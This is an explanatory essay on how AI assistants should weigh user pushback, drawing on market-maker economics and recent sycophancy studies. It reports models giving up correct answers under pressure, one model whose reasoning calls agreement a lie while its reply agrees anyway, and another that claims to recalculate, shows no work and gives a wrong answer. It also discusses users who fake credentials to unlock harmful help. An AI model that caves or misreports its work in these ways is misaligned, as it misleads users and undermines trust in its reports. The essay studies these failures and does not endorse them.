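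On a question with four options, such factors would be appropriate for a source who is right about 71% to 95% of the time, if mistaken sources choose evenly among the wrong options. That accuracy is reasonable to assume for a professor but generous for an anonymous user. The comparison is rough because a model's probabilities for answer letters may not be well-calibrated beliefs.

The distinction also shows why a low cave rate can mislead. Training made the models more confident in their own answers, so a suggestion often failed to change an answer even though it shifted the odds just as much. That confidence also makes wrong answers harder to correct.

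Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three tests of sycophancy to track three open model families through training. By the end of fine-tuning on example conversations, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

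The two studies seem to disagree about base models. On Yang and colleagues' test of caving, the base model behind Tülu 3 gave up correct answers 59% of the time, more often than any later version. Yao and colleagues found that the same base model largely kept its answer after a bare challenge. But the rebuttals from Yang and colleagues' simulated users claimed authority, gave justifications and cited sources, which could well change the answer of a base model that already gives weight to claims in a text.

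Together, these results make it unlikely that preference training is the only cause of sycophancy. People's approval could still contribute, since preference training made some models more sycophantic, and people may also choose agreeable replies when they write or select example conversations. Both studies used small open models, so sycophancy might have arisen differently in large commercial ones.

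### When a challenge prompts a recheck

A model that changes its answer after "Are you sure?" may be correcting an error. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged every answer that four small open models gave to a set of multiple-choice questions. The challenge followed right and wrong answers alike, so its likelihood ratio was exactly 1 and it gave no evidence about whether an answer was right.

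Lee varied how much the models could write before giving a final answer. A token is a word or part of a word, and the limit was 96 tokens in some runs and 1,024 in others. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions:

| Limit on the reply | Accuracy before the challenge | Cave rate | Correction rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
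| 1,024 tokens | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

With the longer replies, the model started with 660 right answers and 340 wrong ones. It abandoned about 90 of the right answers but corrected about 147 of the wrong ones, for a net gain of about 57 right answers. Judged by the cave rate alone, longer replies would seem to have made the model worse.

Lee derives a general rule for when such a challenge helps. Let a be the share of answers that are right beforehand, k the cave rate and c the correction rate. Then:

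change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

The first term counts the wrong answers that the model corrects, and the second counts the right answers that it loses. The two are equal when accuracy is at the break-even point:

a* = c ÷ (c + k)

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, a* is 43.2 ÷ (43.2 + 13.6), or 76%. The model's accuracy was 66%, which is below a*, so the challenge helped. With short replies, a* was 59%, so the challenge did slight harm, though the loss could be due to chance.

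An objection that carries no evidence can still improve a language model's answer by prompting the model to do more work, because the model may not have worked out what its information implies before answering. This has no counterpart in the dealer models. A dealer who knows that an order came from a noise trader learns nothing from it, because the dealer's price already reflects everything the dealer's information implies.

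A developer could get the same benefit by having the model check its answers before the user sees them. If checking every answer is too expensive or would do more harm than good, users' objections can help the developer choose which ones to check. In that case, the *a* in Lee's rule should be the accuracy of the disputed answers, not of all answers.

Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time and has Qwen3-4B's cave and correction rates for long replies. Rechecking every answer would lower its accuracy by 2.2 points. But if users' objections have a ratio of 4, only half of the disputed answers are right, and rechecking just those would raise their accuracy by about 15 points. With the ratio of about 1.2 from Huang's real conversations, roughly 76% of disputed answers are right, which is almost exactly the break-even point for rechecking them.

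The benefit of pushback depends on whether the model has anything to recheck. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested small open models on questions with short factual answers and found that challenges and repeated requests almost never repaired an error. Qwen2.5-7B made 81 errors that remained after one request to answer again. Further requests fixed two of them, and starting a new chat fixed none. Telling the model the right answer fixed 75–95%, depending on the wording.

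Tran also gave models a retrieved sentence. A sentence that contained the answer fixed 67–76% of such errors, while one that lacked it fixed at most 12% by the main scoring method. Thinking harder can uncover a mistake in a calculation, but it is less likely to produce a forgotten date. An assistant whose user disputes the 1874 date should therefore search the archive before reconsidering at length.

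Larger models sometimes recheck their answers and sometimes simply give in. In their arithmetic test, Huang and Zhang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out new calculations in 15% of its replies when it was only asked again, but in 70–91% after most of the polite objections. Between 85% and 94% of the replies with new calculations ended with the right answer. When the user stated a contrary opinion, Sonnet 4.6 dropped wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points.

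Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 percentage points. A single rate of answer changes for each model would hide this difference. When the user stated the same opinion, 98% of the model's replies without visible calculations changed sides. In one conversation, it said it would recalculate, showed no calculation and then gave a new, wrong value.

### Resisting errors and accepting corrections

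A developer who trains a model to resist mistaken users may also make it resist informed ones. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted a user's answer with how often they adopted one from a source described as trustworthy. In half of the cases, the model started with a wrong answer and the user or source offered the right one.

| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted the credible source's answer |
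|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much better if we count only the user's suggestions, but it also rejected the credible source nearly three quarters of the time. Credibility made a difference of only 6 points for Opus 5, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5. The gap may reflect how firmly each model held its original answer, so it doesn't prove that Opus 5 gives evidence too little weight. But a low rate of agreement with users isn't enough to establish good judgment.

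The researchers next tried to reduce sycophancy without retraining, using instructions that mentioned only the user. For the open models, they also used activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal signals as it runs. Methods that reduced deference to users also tended to reduce deference to credible sources. The correlation between the two reductions was 0.87 for commercial models and 0.90 for open ones. Each comparison was within a single model, so differences between models in how firmly they held their answers can't explain these correlations.

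In a further experiment, Shapira and colleagues looked for a shared cause inside two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They estimated which of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, contributed most to sycophantic answers. Of the model's billions of weights, they protected those that mattered most for ordinary questions, then set 1,000 of the rest to zero.

Removing the chosen weights reduced sycophancy, even on new questions and under new forms of pressure, and left general performance nearly unchanged. But the altered models also accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and tools, although the researchers had not used examples of such corrections to choose the weights. For comparison, the researchers also removed similar weights at random.

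The researchers then repeated the search using only examples of deference to reliable sources. About a third of the 1,000 weights it selected were the same as before. When they repeated the original search with different examples of sycophancy, 70–85% were the same, so sycophancy and deference to reliable sources seem to rely on some of the same weights but not all.

Lee also found no steering method that reduced only caving. In one setting, steering lowered Qwen3-4B's cave rate from 6.1% to zero, but it lowered the correction rate from 13.8% to 1.5% and left overall accuracy unchanged. Steering the model only when its answer was probably right raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Steering with perfect knowledge of which answers were right would have raised it by 6.9 points, so the main obstacle was telling right answers from wrong ones.

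These results don't show that the trade-off is unavoidable, because Shapira and colleagues told the models to reply with only an option letter, and Lee ran most of the steering tests with no room for reasoning. When Lee's models had to reply briefly, an internal signal that predicted whether they would correct a wrong answer also helped predict whether they would abandon a right one. That link disappeared when replies were long. A model with room to check its answer may be able to use reasons that a one-letter reply leaves out, though nobody has shown that this would remove the trade-off in the largest models.

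Chen and colleagues offer a possible way to reduce deference more selectively. Disabling the attention heads that carried a user's opinion removed most sycophantic agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, with only a small loss of accuracy on plain questions. But that accuracy doesn't show whether the altered model would still accept a right answer from a user, so a developer needs to test a fix with informed users as well as mistaken ones.

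### Twenty-five turns of disagreement

Most of these experiments end after one objection, but real arguments can go on much longer. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a confidently mistaken user who would never concede. It answered each of the assistant's messages with a new argument, for up to 25 turns. Each conversation began with a question that contained either a factual error or a stereotype.

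The researchers counted a collapse only when the assistant asserted the false claim in its own voice as a general truth.

| Model | Factual errors: collapsed within 5 turns | Factual errors: collapsed within 25 turns | Stereotypes: collapsed within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 20% |

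The factual figures include the 2–8% of cases in which a model did not state the correct position at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which could have affected its own score, but a human reviewer agreed with 88% of the verdicts in a sample.

A short test would have missed many of these failures. GPT-5.6 Terra had endorsed none of the stereotypes after five turns, but had endorsed 20% by the end. The simulated user also mattered. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 50% of the factual questions within five turns against the adaptive user, compared with 20% against a fixed script.

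As the earlier calculations showed, a long argument with one person should not keep lowering an assistant's confidence unless the later messages contain new evidence. The simulated user's new arguments were mostly fallacies chosen from a list. The assistant's position weakened 44% of the time after emotional appeals, compared with 20% after faulty logical arguments and 22% after direct disagreement, even though emotional appeals seldom provide evidence about whether a fact is true. However, the simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have turned to emotional appeals when the assistant was already wavering.

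Three of the commercial models showed some of their reasoning. When they gave in to pushback on factual questions, the correct fact still appeared in the reasoning 83% of the time for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 50% of the time for Claude. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek's reasoning included a statement that agreeing would be a lie and a plan to add a correction, but its reply agreed with the user and left out the correction.

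This evidence fits the approval-seeking explanation better than Shapira and colleagues' experiments do. A correct fact in the reasoning doesn't prove that the model still rated it the most probable answer, since reasoning can include a claim and then reject it. The traffic light case is clearer because the reasoning explicitly treated the user's claim as false. A model may give an unsupported claim too much weight after one message, and later agree with a claim that its reasoning still treats as false. Reducing the first error would not necessarily prevent the second.

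The simulated user in these conversations was always wrong. An assistant that never changed its answer would therefore have scored almost perfectly, even if it would also have ignored every user who was right.

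## Users who push back in order to mislead

Tang and colleagues instructed their simulated user to defend a false claim to the end, but some real users choose to do so. Manipulation here means pushback intended to move an assistant away from what the user believes is true, or towards an action it would otherwise decline. For example, a user might know that the station opened in 1874 but argue for an earlier date to use in a property listing. The definition excludes a user who has confused two stations, however long they argue, and one who insists that two and two make five only to find out whether the assistant will agree.

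A manipulative user can still be right by accident. Suppose the station opened in 1874, but the user believes it opened in 1876. If they argue for 1874 as a trick, they push the assistant towards the truth.

### Adding misleading users to the model

The Glosten–Milgrom model has no traders who deliberately sell good assets, so the formula for pushback needs an extension. Let m be the share of users who object exactly when the answer is right. As before, μ is the share of informed users, who object exactly when it is wrong, and everyone else objects at the rate ν. Then:

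likelihood ratio = (μ + (1 − μ − m)ν) ÷ (m + (1 − μ − m)ν)

With μ = 0.2 and ν = 1/2, an assistant that starts at 80% should respond to one bare objection as follows:

| Share of misleading users (m) | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after an objection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 73% |
| 10% | 1.22 | 77% |
| 20% | 1 | 80% |
| 30% | 0.82 | 83% |

When users who try to mislead are as common as informed ones, the two groups cancel out and an objection carries no information. If users who try to mislead are more common, an objection is evidence that the answer is right. These users also don't object to wrong answers, so agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right.

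Users who push back in order to mislead do more damage where groundless pushback is rare. In the thousand station conversations, users objected to 40 right answers and 40 wrong ones. Suppose 5% of users, who would otherwise have stayed silent, now object exactly when the assistant's date is right. That adds 40 objections to right answers, so the ratio falls from 4 to 2, and the assistant's confidence after an objection should be 67% instead of 50%. In the population where half of the uninformed users object, the same 5% would lower the ratio only from 1.5 to 1.35.

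The formula describes the worst case, in which these users know the truth and always oppose it. The property seller is less harmful, because someone who wants one particular false date will object to nearly every other date, right or wrong, which is close to groundless pushback. If the 10% in the table were all like the seller, the ratio would be 1.44 instead of 1.22.

A ratio below 1 is also unlikely to last if manipulation is the cause. Once objections make the assistant more confident in its answer, a misleading user does better by saying nothing. Misleading users who notice this will stop objecting, and the ratio will rise back towards 1. People who sincerely believe a popular myth don't have this reason to stop, so they can keep the ratio below 1 indefinitely.

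### Whether the assistant can know m

A developer can't measure m just by checking which disputed answers were right. Suppose users object to 55% of wrong answers and 45% of right ones. Those rates fit a population with 20% informed users and 10% misleading ones equally as well as a population with 10% informed users and no misleading ones. The ratio of the two rates is 1.22 in both cases, so the developer doesn't need to know which population is real to interpret a single bare objection. Huang's rates from real conversations also include any misleading users in the data.

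If the developer has no such rates, the average of the plausible values of m is enough for one objection, as it was for μ. An assistant that considers 0 and 20% equally likely should use 10% and lower its confidence to 77%. A more cautious assistant would plan for the worst case. *Underreaction and dynamic inconsistency in communication games under noise* (2023) models a receiver who does this because it doesn't know how often messages arrive by error. The receiver reacts less to a message than it had planned to before the message arrived. An assistant that treated m this way would assume 20% and ignore every bare objection, even though informed users would on average outnumber misleading ones by two to one.

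The value of m also depends on how the assistant responds, which is a harder problem. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study decisions based on data that people can alter, such as the credit scores a bank uses. In their model, the more weight the decision-maker gives the data, the more people game it and the less informative it becomes.

In their illustration, the right weight is 1 if nobody games the data. Once the decision-maker uses that weight, people start gaming the data, and the weight becomes too high. Repeated adjustment leads to a weight of 0.7, which is correct given the gaming it causes. Yet the decision-maker would do better to commit to about 0.6, which causes less gaming. The data would then justify a weight of about 0.75, but using that weight would increase the gaming again.

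Their model reproduces these figures if people's natural behaviour and their ability to game vary equally and independently. As a percentage of the error from ignoring the data, and after allowing for the average amount of gaming, the mean squared error is then 87% at a weight of 1, 30% at 0.7 and 27% at about 0.6. Most of the improvement comes from taking the gaming into account at all, and deliberately underusing the data reduces the error slightly further.

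This is a reason for an assistant to give little weight to anything users could easily learn to fake, such as a claim of certainty. Going further, to the equivalent of 0.6, would make the assistant slightly stubborn towards every sincere user in order to discourage those who want to mislead it. That is hard to justify for station dates, which few people want to falsify, but may be worthwhile for a shop's refund rules.

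A trader can profit from knowing that dealers must respond in a fixed way. Aggarwal and Wu (2006), in *Stock Market Manipulations*, describe how Citigroup placed orders to sell €11 billion of European government bonds within two minutes in August 2004. The trading system's rules required market makers to keep offering prices with narrow spreads, so they could not adjust fast enough. Citigroup later bought back €4 billion of bonds and made €15 million.

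### When manipulation by trading pays

Without such rules, a trader who tries to move a price usually loses money. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, so the trader buys high and sells low. But *Stock-Price Manipulation* (Allen and Gale, 1992) showed that a speculator with no information can profit just by buying and then selling shares, if investors think the speculator might be informed. As Aggarwal and Wu explain, other traders can't tell whether a large buyer knows that the stock is undervalued or is only trying to raise its price.

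A misleading user depends on informed users in the same way. If no users were informed, the assistant would have no reason to change its answer when a user objects without giving evidence. When honest users are right more often, the assistant should defer to users more, which lets a dishonest user gain more.

Aggarwal and Wu found a similar pattern in 142 manipulation cases that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pursued from 1990 to 2001. The manipulators were typically people who might well have had private information, such as company insiders, brokers and large shareholders. Most cases involved small, thinly traded markets. The sample includes only cases that regulators caught, so more skilful manipulators may have behaved differently.

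The users who may well know something the assistant doesn't are those describing their own situation. In the earlier example, users objected to 2% of correct statements about their situation and 60% of wrong ones, so an objection lowered the assistant's confidence from 80% to 12%. If another 2% of users objected only to correct statements, its confidence should still fall to 21%. The assistant will therefore usually believe a customer who falsely says that a parcel never arrived. But most lies of this kind gain the user nothing. For example, someone who lies about which version of a program they have will get instructions that don't work.

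Unlike Allen and Gale's speculator, a misleading user never has to reverse the trade. The property seller gets the false date, puts it in the listing and leaves. Such a user is more like a politician who bets on their own victory to make their campaign look stronger. The politician may lose the bet and still gain if voters or donors believe the price.

### Whether anyone corrects the price

Manipulators of this kind can make prices more accurate. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adds a manipulator to a model like Kyle's. The manipulator wants the price to be near a target that the other traders don't know. The other traders allow for the push they expect, so the average target doesn't affect the price. The unpredictable part of the push acts like noise trading and gives informed traders more to gain.

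Extra noise alone leaves accuracy unchanged in Kyle's basic model. Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* explains that manipulators improve accuracy because other traders expect to win money from them, and so trade more and collect more information. He adds that a single purchase can still mislead people who think the buyer might know something. The gain in accuracy is an average over everything a manipulator might want and everything traders might know.

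Experiments suggest that traders only partly correct manipulated prices. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, placed random bets in 817 markets on Manifold, a site where users mostly bet with a currency they could donate to charity. Each bet raised or lowered the price by 5 percentage points, and a control group of markets received no bet. Other traders had reversed about 25% of the effect after a week and 44% after 60 days. A smaller experiment with money that users could withdraw gave broadly similar results.

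Correction was faster in markets with more traders and on questions that also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site. In the first week, traders reversed 47% of the effect when the question was also on Metaculus, compared with 23% when it wasn't, though this difference was only weakly significant. They reversed 33% in markets with more than the median number of traders, compared with 17% in the rest. Nobody randomly assigned these features, so they may not have caused the differences. A determined manipulator can also do more damage than a single random bet. In laboratory markets, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found that well-funded manipulators whose only aim was manipulation could stop a market from producing informative prices.

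A private conversation has no mechanism like Hanson and Oprea's. When the property seller persuades an assistant to accept a false date, no other user sees the mistake or can profit by correcting it. More misleading users lower the ratio without attracting anyone who knows better. The developer might discover the problem by reviewing many conversations, but only after the listing is online.

The assistant can still look for information from outside the conversation, such as an archive. A second language model that reads only the same conversation is a much poorer substitute for a rival trader. It resembles the traders in Aggarwal and Wu's model who have no information of their own and try to infer it from past prices, trading volume and rumours. Adding more of these traders can make manipulation more profitable, because they compete to buy what the manipulator is selling. Hanson and Oprea's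 result is consistent with this, because it depends on traders who know or can find out something about the asset itself.

### Earning trust in order to spend it

In *Informed Manipulation*, Chakraborty and Yilmaz showed that an insider will sometimes trade against their own information to mislead dealers, if the dealers are unsure whether an insider exists and there are many rounds of trading. The insider loses money on that trade but profits later from the dealers' confusion.

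Takayama, in *Price Manipulation, Dynamic Informed Trading and Tame Equilibria*, works out how many rounds manipulation takes in a version of the Glosten–Milgrom model where one insider keeps returning. If the insider's chance of trading in each round is μ, and μ is small enough, there is no manipulation when the number of rounds is about 1/μ or fewer. For μ = 1%, that would be 100 rounds, in which the insider expects to trade only once. Misleading the dealer first and profiting afterwards takes at least two trades.

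A user can do something similar by giving good corrections before a bad one. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust a source whose motives are unknown. The source can show reliability only through its actions, so even one with bad motives may give accurate information until it gains more by misleading the person than by keeping their trust.

How strongly a record of correct pushback suggests that a user is honest depends on how often misleading users would have made false corrections by that point. Suppose 900 of 1,000 returning users are honest and always right, and the other 100 plan to mislead the assistant eventually. Each user makes ten corrections on minor points. If the 100 make only true corrections at this stage, they still make up 10% of the users with perfect records. If instead each of their corrections had a 50% chance of being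 false, only about one in 9,000 users with perfect records would be planning to mislead. Being right about minor points is therefore weak evidence that a user will be honest about something important, because a patient liar loses little by telling the truth about minor points.

A few false corrections may not expose such a user either. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Bénabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to sources with imperfect information. In this version honest sources also make mistakes, so a dishonest one can mislead people repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

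A receiver may be right to keep trusting a source that will sometimes lie. In *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022), a strategic sender with a very high reputation always lies when that helps, and the receiver still believes every recommendation. If 950 of 1,000 trusted users are honest and 50 are about to lie, an assistant that believes all of them is right 95% of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on what the 50 can do with the assistant's help.

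A source's motives can also matter more than its track record. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considers an adviser who may be honest or may always recommend the same thing. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, honest advisers are right 90% of the time, and 20% of advisers always recommend the first answer. An adviser who recommends the first answer has a 77% chance of being right. One who recommends the second has a 90% chance, because only an honest adviser would do so. By this reasoning, an assistant should readily believe a customer who says the refund period is shorter than the assistant had stated, since a customer trying to gain from misleading it would claim a longer one.

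Morris also finds that an honest adviser who expects to be consulted again may hide a true but suspicious-sounding opinion so that people will listen next time. If the adviser cares enough about the future, the advice conveys no information. An assistant that remembered users and held certain corrections against them could have the same effect. A nurse who knew that disputing a dose would make the assistant distrust her later might leave a dangerous error uncorrected.

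### When intent can be ignored

In most factual disputes, the assistant doesn't have to work out what the user intends, because the likelihood ratio for "that's wrong" already averages over everyone who might have typed it. On public facts that ratio seems to be low, so a liar gains very little from a bare objection. Knowing the user's intent for certain would help, since an objection from someone who disputes only right answers would confirm the answer, but the words "that's wrong" don't reveal intent.

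If the assistant can check a user's reason, such as an error in a command, the reason is equally good whether or not the user is honest. The remaining danger is that a misleading user can quote a real document and omit another that contradicts it. An assistant that has confirmed a quotation should also search for other sources on the same question.

An attempt to influence someone also doesn't prove that the claim is false. Yadlin argues in *Is Stock Manipulation Bad?* that people who manipulate a share price often know or believe that the share is mispriced. Similarly, a user who invents a doctorate to win an argument about the station may be right about the date.

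### Claims that would unlock a harmful action

A user's intent matters when the consequences of the assistant's help depend on the user. Suppose a user asks for information that a toxicologist could need for work but someone else could use to hurt a person. The assistant declines, and the user replies that it is wrong to refuse because they are a toxicologist. The assistant can't find out who is asking or why by checking facts about the poison.

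Sobel's *Signaling Games* (2007) explains that people can usually rely on a doctor's diplomas because doctors face heavy penalties for misrepresenting their credentials. A user who types that she is a toxicologist usually faces no such penalty for lying, so her claim is cheap talk.

Suppose 1,000 users make this request, of whom 980 are harmless and 20 would hurt someone. After the assistant refuses, 588 of the harmless users and 9 of the dangerous ones claim to be professionals. Of the 597 users who make the claim, 588 are harmless, so the claim raises the chance that a user is harmless only from 98% to 98.5%.

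The assistant should help if the odds that a user is harmless exceed the ratio of the harm of helping a dangerous user to the harm of refusing a harmless one. The user's claim changes this decision only if the ratio is between 49 and 65. At a ratio of 10, the assistant should help everyone, with or without the claim, and at 1,000 it should refuse everyone.

Even this small effect would probably disappear if the claim worked. If all 20 dangerous users learned to make it, the odds that a user claiming to be a professional was harmless would fall to 29 to 1, below the 49 to 1 for users in general. If all the harmless users made the claim too, the odds would return to 49 to 1 and the claim would carry no information.

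Verification outside the conversation can make a much larger difference. Suppose a hospital provides the assistant through a staff login that half of the harmless users have and only one in 2,000 dangerous users could obtain. A login multiplies the odds that the user is harmless by 1,000, to 49,000 to 1, so the assistant can help even when a mistake would be 1,000 times as bad as a refusal.

Without a login, a real toxicologist would get the same refusal as a dangerous user, which hurts someone who told the truth. The assistant should not make this worse by accusing the user of lying. At odds of 65 to 1, the user is almost certainly harmless, so the assistant can truthfully say that it is refusing because it can't verify the claim and a rare mistake would be too harmful.

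## Rules for revising an answer, tested on cases

During a conversation, an assistant rarely has figures for who objects and how often they are right, so it needs rules that don't require those figures. The table lists eight, each of which depends on a condition that can fail. They follow from the calculations so far, although no published source derives them from market models.

| Rule | Condition it depends on |
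|---|---|
| Give an answer whose confidence already allows for foreseeable objections | The assistant can work out what a well-informed user might say |
| Move by the likelihood ratio and not by tone | Users who are wrong sound about as certain as users who are right |
| Count new evidence and not repetitions | The user would have repeated the objection whether or not it was right |
| Weight users by what they are in a position to know | The assistant can tell a public fact from the user's own situation |
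| Recheck before replying | The assistant has a calculation to redo or a source to look up |
| Ask for a reason when it could change the decision | Users who are right can produce a reason more easily than users who are wrong |
| Set a higher bar for risky actions than for beliefs | Someone can estimate how much harm each kind of error would do |
| Say what changed and why | The stated reason is what actually changed the answer |

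An assistant that allows for foreseeable objections is doing what a dealer does when setting a no-regret quote. Suppose the assistant knows that local histories often confuse this station with the next one down the line. If a user's mention of that fact would make it less sure of 1874, it should be less sure already. But it shouldn't lower its confidence just because someone might object. It can't know in advance whether this user has the opening-day poster, and its confidence after the user's next message, averaged over everything the user might say, equals its confidence now.

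A series of objections can contain very little evidence. TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes a test from November 2026 in which the presenter Mikah Sargent asked ChatGPT for the capital of Australia, and it correctly answered Canberra. He replied "Are you sure?", then that he was pretty sure it was Sydney, then that he was getting frustrated and ChatGPT should just admit he was right. "Are you sure?" is almost no evidence that Canberra is wrong. People tend to name Sydney when they don't know the answer, so naming it suggests, if anything, that the user is mistaken. The frustration is weak evidence too, because someone who wrongly believes the capital is Sydney will also get frustrated. An assistant should therefore be at least as sure of Canberra after these objections as it was before.

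The same page quotes Tianyu Jiang of the University of Cincinnati, whose team found that chatbots rejected a crazy idea at first but gave in after a few more turns. The university adds that AI companies have made substantial changes since the study.

The assistant should recheck its answer before estimating who the user is, because if it finds its own mistake, the mix of users no longer matters. Even without feedback, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the errors that Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted, and Qwen3-8B fixed 43%. A recheck can also make a right answer wrong, and Lee's break-even formula gives the point at which this harm outweighs the benefit of fixing errors.

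The rule about saying what changed doesn't come from the market models, since a dealer can change a price without explaining it, but it is useful in conversation. If the assistant says "I'm less sure of 1874 now, because you remember the date on the plaque", the user knows which evidence counted and can say if they meant a different plaque. The user can't tell from "You're right, I apologise" whether the assistant found an error or merely gave way. The explanation has to be true, though, and an empty promise to recalculate, like Claude Haiku 4.5's, is worse than no explanation.

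### What a question is worth

Asking "How do you know?" takes up the user's time and may annoy them, so the assistant should ask only if some possible reply would change what it does next.

In the earlier example of 1,000 conversations, 20% of users are informed and half of the others object at random. Users object to 320 right answers and 120 wrong ones, so the assistant is 73% sure that a disputed answer is right. We now assume that the assistant asks every objector for a source it can check, and that objectors supply one 70% of the time when the answer is wrong and 10% of the time when it is right.

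| The user's reply | Right answers | Wrong answers | Confidence in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a checkable source | 32 | 84 | 28% |
| Gives no source | 288 | 36 | 89% |

An objector is seven times as likely to give a source if the assistant's answer is wrong, so a source lowers the odds that the answer is right from 2.67 to 0.38. An objector is three times as likely to give no source if the answer is right, so the lack of one raises the odds to 8. The average probability that the answer is right, over all 440 objectors, is still 73%, so asking for a source doesn't move the assistant's confidence in a predictable direction. It does separate the disputed answers into a group that is mostly wrong and a group that is mostly right.

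If an assistant had to keep or drop each answer without asking, it would keep all 440, including 120 wrong ones. If it asks, it drops the 116 answers disputed with a source and keeps the other 324. It then makes 68 errors, keeping 36 wrong answers and dropping 32 right ones. Asking 440 questions therefore prevents 52 errors, or about one for every eight or nine questions. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the assistant should ask whenever the bother of a question is less than about 12% of the harm of an error.

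When one error is worse than the other, the decision depends on the ratio of the harm of keeping a wrong answer to the harm of dropping a right one. The user's reply to a request for a source can change the decision only if this ratio is between 0.38 and 8. For the bronze plaque, the ratio was 10, so the assistant shouldn't keep the date even if the user offers no source. It should skip the question and check the archive. Asking helps most when the assistant would otherwise be undecided. At a ratio of 2.67, each question prevents, on average, harm equal to 44% of the harm of dropping a right answer.

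These results depend on the 70% and 10% figures. If only 10% of objectors could supply a source in either case, the assistant's confidence would stay at 73% whatever the user replied. Users might also learn that any link will do. If 40% of those who object to right answers supplied one, a source would lower the assistant's confidence only to 60%. If the two errors were equally bad, the assistant would then keep its answer with or without a source, so asking for one would be pointless.

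The calculation assumes the assistant hasn't yet opened the source. Once it has, the contents matter far more than the fact that the user sent a link. Models don't always make this distinction. Shapira and colleagues gave models a wrong answer, either through a lookup tool the model had called or through a user who said the tool had returned it. The user's report moved most models nearly as much as the tool's output did. Anyone can type such a report in seconds, so an assistant with access to the tool should run the lookup itself.

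### Sums, doses and company policies

The likelihood ratio of a user's objection matters least in arithmetic, where the assistant can check the answer itself. Suppose a user asks for 17 × 24, the assistant answers 408, and the user says that's wrong. The assistant can recalculate it another way, as 17 × 20 plus 17 × 4, which is 340 + 68 = 408. If that leaves it 99.9% sure, even an objection with a likelihood ratio of 30 would lower its confidence only to 97%. If the user repeats the denial without pointing to a step, the assistant has no reason to check again.

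The assistant should still show the two parts and ask where the user's figure differs. The user might reply that they meant 17 × 2⁴, which is 272, and that the exponent lost its formatting when they pasted the question. Each would then have the right answer to a different problem. Market-making models don't cover this kind of dispute, because in them the dealer and the trader always agree on which asset they are trading. It must be fairly common in conversations, and an assistant that only defends its multiplication will miss it.

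A disputed dose is harder because it involves several claims. Suppose the assistant states the maximum dose of a drug and is 95% sure. A user replies that she is a nurse and the dose is too high. A nurse is well placed to know her ward's protocol, but the product label is better evidence of the licensed dose than her memory or the assistant's. On its own, her statement that she is a nurse is what game theorists call cheap talk, because anyone can say it and the assistant can't verify it.

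If nurses object to 40% of wrong doses and 1% of right ones, her objection lowers the assistant's confidence from 95% to 32%. But if only half of the people who say they are nurses really are, and the other half object to 5% of doses whether right or wrong, an objection is only 7.5 times as likely when the dose is wrong as when it is right, down from 40 times. The assistant's confidence should then fall to 72% instead of 32%.

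The assistant should recommend checking the label or asking a pharmacist, whether or not the user is a nurse. If a wrong dose would do 100 times the harm of a short delay, the odds that the dose is right must exceed 100 to 1 before anyone relies on it. They were only 19 to 1 before she objected, so the assistant should have recommended a check in its first answer, and her objection makes one more urgent. The assistant should not ask her to prove her point with ward records that she may have no right to share.

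If she had called the dose too low, the same reasoning would stop the assistant from endorsing a higher one on her word. But a delay can also be dangerous, for example when a patient with sepsis needs an antibiotic. The harm ratio might then be 3 instead of 100, and the assistant would have to weigh two serious errors against each other. The rules don't specify the harm ratio. A hospital could set it in advance for an assistant it gives to its staff, but a general-purpose chatbot has to guess.

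A question about an employer's policy is mostly about the user's own situation. Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that a user needs receipts only for larger expenses, and the user replies that their company requires one for every expense. At the rates assumed earlier for such questions, the assistant's confidence should fall to 12%. It should accept the correction and explain that it had based its answer on what most companies do.

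An objection carries a different weight if the company itself runs the assistant and has given it the staff handbook. The assistant might then start out 98% confident in its answer. The answer is most likely to be wrong because the handbook is out of date, but employees also sometimes misremember rules. If they object to 3% of right statements and 30% of wrong ones, an objection lowers the assistant's confidence to 83%. The assistant should quote the clause and give the handbook's date, so that the employee can say whether there is a newer version.

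If an employee writes, "Our policy is that nobody gets overtime pay, so it's legal," the assistant should accept that the policy exists but check whether it is legal, because the policy's existence is weak evidence that it is.

### Recent events and moral questions

When the facts may have changed since the assistant's training data ended, whether it should revise its answer depends mostly on how confident it should have been before the pushback. Suppose a user asks who runs a government agency, and the training data ended 18 months ago. The assistant may be 99% sure who ran the agency then. But if a fifth of agency heads leave each year, the chance that person is still there is only 72%.

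The user now says that she resigned in March. Suppose 30% of users would say so if she had left, and 1% would say so by mistake if she hadn't. The same objection leads to very different conclusions:

| Starting confidence | Confidence after the objection |
|---|---|
| 99%, as if the training data were current | 77% |
| 72%, allowing for the time that has passed | 8% |

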